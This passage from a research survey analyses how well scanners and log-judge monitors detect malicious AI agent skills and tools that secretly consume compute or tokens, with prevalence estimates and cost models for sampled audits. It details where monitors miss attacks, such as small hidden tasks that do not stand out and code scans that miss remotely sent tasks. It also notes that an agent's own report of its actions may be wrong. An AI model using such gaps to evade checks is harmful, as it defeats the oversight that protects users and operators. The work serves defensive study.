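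The best published detection rate for cryptocurrency mining comes from a weak test. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents SkillFortify, a scanner that infers a skill's capabilities from its code and instructions and compares them with those the skill declares. In a test on 540 artificial skills, it found 250 of the 270 malicious ones, including all 12 cryptocurrency miners, and raised no false alarms.

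Detecting 12 out of 12 mining skills is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 76 percent, even if the 12 were a random sample. They were not, because a program generated the whole collection. The scanner's patterns and the test attacks are also based on the same earlier incidents. Pattern matching produced every detection, and the more elaborate data-flow analysis added none. SkillFortify may therefore recognise typical mining commands but not heavy computation, in which case it would do no better than other scanners on the CPU tools in *MalTool*. The paper says that real harmless skills would be a harder test of the false positive rate.

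Other groups combine scanning with a trial run. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) adds an optional sandbox test to its rules for Python code and tool descriptions. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), an agent tries each skill in a sandbox that records its actions, processes, network connections and file changes. These records are needed because the agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. They do not include processor load.

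*AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) limits how much an agent can request from a tool. A language model reads each tool's definition and identifies arguments that could cause a heavy load, such as the number of images. A load test then finds the highest value at which fewer than 0.1 percent of calls fail, and a gateway between the agent and the server rejects requests above that value. Of 937 real tools, 441 had at least one such argument. The model identified 85.7 percent of these tools with a precision of 96.8 percent, which implies about 12 false alarms among the other 496.

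In the main test, 200 users each requested 1,000 images at once. Four requests succeeded without AEGIS and all 200 with it. But the limit was ten images, and the gateway is supposed to reject anything larger, so it is unclear what counted as a success. The test also involved only one tool, which the researchers had built.

AEGIS protects servers from agents that ask for too much, whereas hidden consumption usually harms the user. Limiting a tool's arguments doesn't restrict work the tool does without being asked. An administrator could perhaps also cap the length of text arguments, which would block the very long calls in Zhou and colleagues' attack. The user would still pay for the first such call.

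## False alarms and the cost of monitoring

Most test sets contain a far larger share of malicious cases than a real registry does, so working out how many alarms would be correct in practice requires estimating how common malicious tools are.

### How common malicious tools are

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills listed on two community registries in January 2026. Pattern matching and a GPT-5.2 review of the skills' instructions narrowed these to 4,287 suspicious skills. The researchers ran those in isolated containers with fake keys as bait, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of the skills searched. One publisher accounted for 85 of the 157.

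The survey reports no cases of resource abuse, but it wasn't designed to detect them. Its definition of a malicious skill lists six behaviours, such as credential theft and remote execution, and none of its 14 search patterns covers processor load or token use. A miner that downloaded its program from a server could still be among the 157 malicious skills under another label. A skill that only wasted tokens would probably have passed. The survey is more informative about credential theft. Of the 157 skills, 107 targeted credentials, in some cases including an access token for Anthropic's models, but it is unknown how the thieves used what they stole.

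The true share is probably above 0.16 percent, because each container ran for only 60 seconds. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed suspicious skills and judged that 93.2 percent contained triggers that had not gone off and 1.9 percent were missed attacks. If all of these were malicious and the sample was representative, the total would be about 4,100 skills, or 4.2 percent. That seems high, because most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed turned out to be legitimate tools.

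Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, come closer to counting resource abuse. They collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and sorted them by behaviour, including a category for mining, denial-of-service attacks and similar abuse. They give no figure for that category, but the counts they do give add up to 694, so it can contain at most nine skills (1.3 percent). This is weak evidence that resource abuse is rare, because they started from published reports of malicious skills, which mostly describe theft, and the category doesn't cover wasted tokens.

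Later work has not filled the gap. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) groups 82 hidden malicious skills by goal. Credential theft and malicious installers are the most common. In October, *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) still cited 157 as the number of malicious skills that researchers had confirmed by running them.

The share of malicious skills can be much higher in a single registry. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, or 1.9 percent of the 3,984 skills that Guo and colleagues reported there. The 76 include copies under new names, and the researchers didn't have time to review every flagged skill. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco estimate from March that one campaign had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20 percent of the registry.

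### How many alarms would be correct

If a share π of cases is malicious, and a detector has detection rate d and false positive rate f, its precision is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to 10,000 cases. The log judge is the one Zhang and colleagues tested on outside work, and the scanner rates come from Hu and colleagues' measurements on Trojan tools that hijack the CPU. The cautious scanner is Cisco's, and the broad one is Bandit. A case is a run for the judge and a tool for the scanners. The scanner rows are approximate because Hu and colleagues counted false alarms by repository.

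| Detector | True and false alarms at 1% | Precision | True and false alarms at 0.16% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log judge, direct question | 61 and 485 | 11% | 10 and 489 | 1.9% |
| Log judge, task deviation | 100 and 8,007 | 1.2% | 16 and 8,075 | 0.2% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 10 and 60 | 14% | 2 and 61 | 2.6% |
| Bandit | 95 and 6,214 | 1.5% | 15 and 6,267 | 0.2% |

The 1 percent is an assumption, since nobody has measured how many runs involve hidden consumption. The 0.16 percent was measured, but it is the share of skills that are malicious in other ways. It also doesn't translate directly into a share of runs, because people use some tools far more than others and a malicious tool may not misbehave every time it is used.

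At a base rate of 0.16 percent, the direct question would need a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent for half its alarms to be correct, but its measured rate is 4.9 percent. The alarm for sudden context growth in *Persistent Billable State* had a much lower false positive rate of 0.19 percent, though it was measured on short and fairly uniform runs.

Guo and colleagues' results show how much a balanced test set can inflate a scanner's precision. They ran 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of the most downloaded harmless ones. The last column shows precision recalculated for a registry in which 0.16 percent of skills are malicious.

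| Scanner | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 80.5% | 0.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 84.6% | 0.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 93.2% | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 26% |

VirusTotal's detection rate rises to 87.9 percent on the 703 skills from ClawHub, because most of them deliver malware that antivirus engines already know. At that rate, if 0.16 percent of all skills were malicious, 58 percent of the skills it flagged would be malicious. But VirusTotal missed every case of processor hijacking in Hu and colleagues' tests.

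Sentry's scanner is more promising for detecting hidden consumption. The test set includes 273 generated skills that mine cryptocurrency, launch denial-of-service attacks or otherwise abuse resources, and the scanner detected over 91 percent of each type of malicious behaviour. Such skills often contain recognisable commands, so the scanner might do worse on the plain computation in *MalTool*. It also flagged almost a quarter of the harmless skills, so a registry could use it only to choose which skills to examine further.

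In their survey, Liu and colleagues used patterns to flag 4,287 skills, of which only 3.7 percent proved malicious. Among the 762 that also behaved suspiciously in a container, the share was 21 percent. The researchers therefore had to read only those 762 closely.

### When monitoring costs more than the theft

Suppose an outside task uses T tokens and occurs in a share p of runs. A monitor that reads M tokens per run and detects a share d of the thefts saves at most p·d·T tokens per run on average. At equal token prices, it pays for itself within those runs only if

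p·d·T > M.

With T = 6,000, roughly what Zhang and colleagues measured, p = 1 percent and d = 0.61, M has to be below about 37 tokens, and no log is that short. Even this limit assumes that the alarm comes before the agent has used any of the 6,000 tokens, whereas a judge that reads finished logs saves nothing in the run it reads.

A typical log is far longer than the limit. An honest DeepSeek run on GAIA research tasks used about 85,000 tokens, but this total counts the same text again at every step. A judge reads the finished log once, which in the earlier twenty-step example is about a tenth of what the agent reads. At that ratio, the DeepSeek log would contain about 8,000 tokens, over 200 times the limit.

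Using a cheaper model to monitor an expensive agent helps, but not enough. At the 2026 list prices behind Dong and colleagues' figures, a million input tokens cost $3 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about $0.14 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A DeepSeek monitor could read about 21 times as much for the same money, or about 780 tokens per run. Reading all 8,000 would be worth the cost only if about one run in ten were attacked. These estimates assume that most of the stolen tokens are input, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and that the cheaper monitor is as accurate as their judge.

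Human review is a much larger expense. If 1 percent of 10,000 runs are attacked, the direct question raises 546 alarms. At ten minutes per alarm (also an assumption), checking them would take 91 hours. The outside tasks in the 100 attacked runs would use 600,000 tokens in total, worth $1.80 at Claude's input price.

The comparison changes when a tool inflates calls. In Zhou and colleagues' attack, Llama-3.3-70B wrote 82,000 output tokens per query. At Claude's output price of $15 per million tokens, that would cost $1.23 per query, or $123 for 100 such runs. A host can catch most of these runs by adding up the usage figures that the provider already sends. This monitor reads no tokens, and its main drawback is that it interrupts some honest runs.

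### Auditing a sample of runs

Reading logs makes more sense when the tool is removed after an alarm, because removal also prevents theft in later runs. The judge then doesn't have to read every log. Suppose it reads one log in k, chosen at random, and the tool gives the agent one outside task per run. Each run has a d/k chance of producing an alarm, so if detections are independent, the first alarm comes after k/d runs on average. With k = 50 and d = 0.61, that is about 82 runs, during which the tool uses about 490,000 tokens for outside work.

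A tool that steals less often takes longer to trigger the alarm. If it attacks a share q of runs, the alarm comes after an average of k/(qd) runs. The average number of attacked runs before the alarm is still k/d, so the amount stolen doesn't change, but the judge has to read many more harmless logs. The table uses k = 50, logs of 8,000 tokens and the judge's false positive rate of 4.9 percent.

| Share of runs attacked | Runs before a correct alarm | Tokens stolen | Tokens the judge reads | False alarms on the way |
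|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82 | 490,000 | 13,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 820 | 490,000 | 130,000 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 8,200 | 490,000 | 1.3 million | 8 |

At 1 percent, the judge reads more tokens than the tool steals, but a cheap monitor would still cost less than the theft. The false alarms here come from the malicious tool's own harmless runs, so acting on one would still remove a malicious tool, even though the flagged run was harmless.

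Most of the expense comes from honest tools, which the judge has to keep auditing without ever finding anything. Suppose each tool on a site is used N times, a share π of the tools is malicious, and those tools attack every run. The average cost per tool, in tokens at the agent's price, is roughly

πkT/d + NM/k,

where the first term is theft before removal and the second is auditing. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

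k = √(NMd/(πT)).

With N = 10,000 and π = 0.16 percent, the cheap monitor's 8,000 tokens cost as much as about 374 of the agent's, and the best k is about 490. Theft and audits then total the equivalent of about 15,000 agent tokens per tool, compared with 96,000 from theft alone if nobody audits. If the monitor is as expensive as the agent, the best k is about 2,250 and the total is about 70,000, so auditing saves only about a quarter.

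The formula leaves out false alarms. If the judge reads the log of one run in 490, it reads about 20 logs from each honest tool over 10,000 runs, and it wrongly flags at least one log for about 64 percent of those tools. A site that removed any tool after a single alarm would lose most of its catalogue.

Waiting for five alarms would reduce the share of honest tools removed to about 0.3 percent. Roughly one in three tools flagged for removal would then be malicious, so a person could reasonably check each one first. Waiting would also make theft before removal five times as large, but the total cost would still be about half of what it would be without audits. These figures again assume that the judge's errors are independent.

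A single company gains less from auditing than a site does, because it may not use any one tool thousands of times. Companies could pool their alarms, but they would probably have to share only the verdicts, because logs often contain private data.

### One-off scans and continuous monitors

Published costs are harder to compare than detection rates, because each study measures something different and many measure no costs at all.

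| Method | When it runs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Infra-Guard | Once per version | About $0.50 and ten minutes per server |
| Agent Audit | Once per version | 0.87 seconds for 22,009 lines |
| DCIChecker | Once per version | About 2.4 model requests per tool |
| Liu and colleagues' survey | Once per skill | 72 hours on a 64-core server, plus manual review |
| Token budgets for subtasks | Every run | 1.4% fewer to 0.2% more tokens |
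| Memory controller in *AgentCgroup* | Every run | 2.8% more time for the highest-priority task |
| Effect analysis with sandboxes | Before and during each call | Not measured |
| Log judge for outside work | After a run | Not reported |

Hu et al. and Guo et al. compare scanners by their errors, not their running costs. Zhang et al. also give no cost for their judge, so the audit calculations use an estimated log length.

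A one-off scan of a popular tool costs little per user, since every user benefits from the same result. If 0.16 percent of tools are malicious and a $0.50 scan catches all of them, finding one costs about $312. At Claude's input price, that would pay for about 17,000 outside tasks of 6,000 tokens each, which a tool with thousands of users could reach quickly. But a code scan misses outside tasks that a remote server sends during a run, and some servers offer no code to scan. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry, found that about a fifth declared no source repository.

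Scan results also go out of date. According to the same census, the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, and servers whose advertised tools had changed without notice had 2.96 times the odds of a serious security finding. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reviewed four earlier security studies of MCP and found that none specified how soon to repeat a check. Rechecking a whole registry also takes time. Later in 2026, Liu and colleagues found 12.6 times as many skills as in January. At the speed of their first survey, the same server would need about 38 days to check them all.

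Sampled audits examine what a tool did in actual runs, so they don't depend on its version, but they find a malicious tool only after it has stolen something. Continuous monitors can stop a run while the tokens are still being used. A token counter adds little enough overhead to run continuously, but a judge that reads the full log usually adds too much. A host can count tokens in every run and send only the unusual runs, plus a small random sample, to the judge. The random sample matters because an outside task often adds too few tokens to make a run look unusual.
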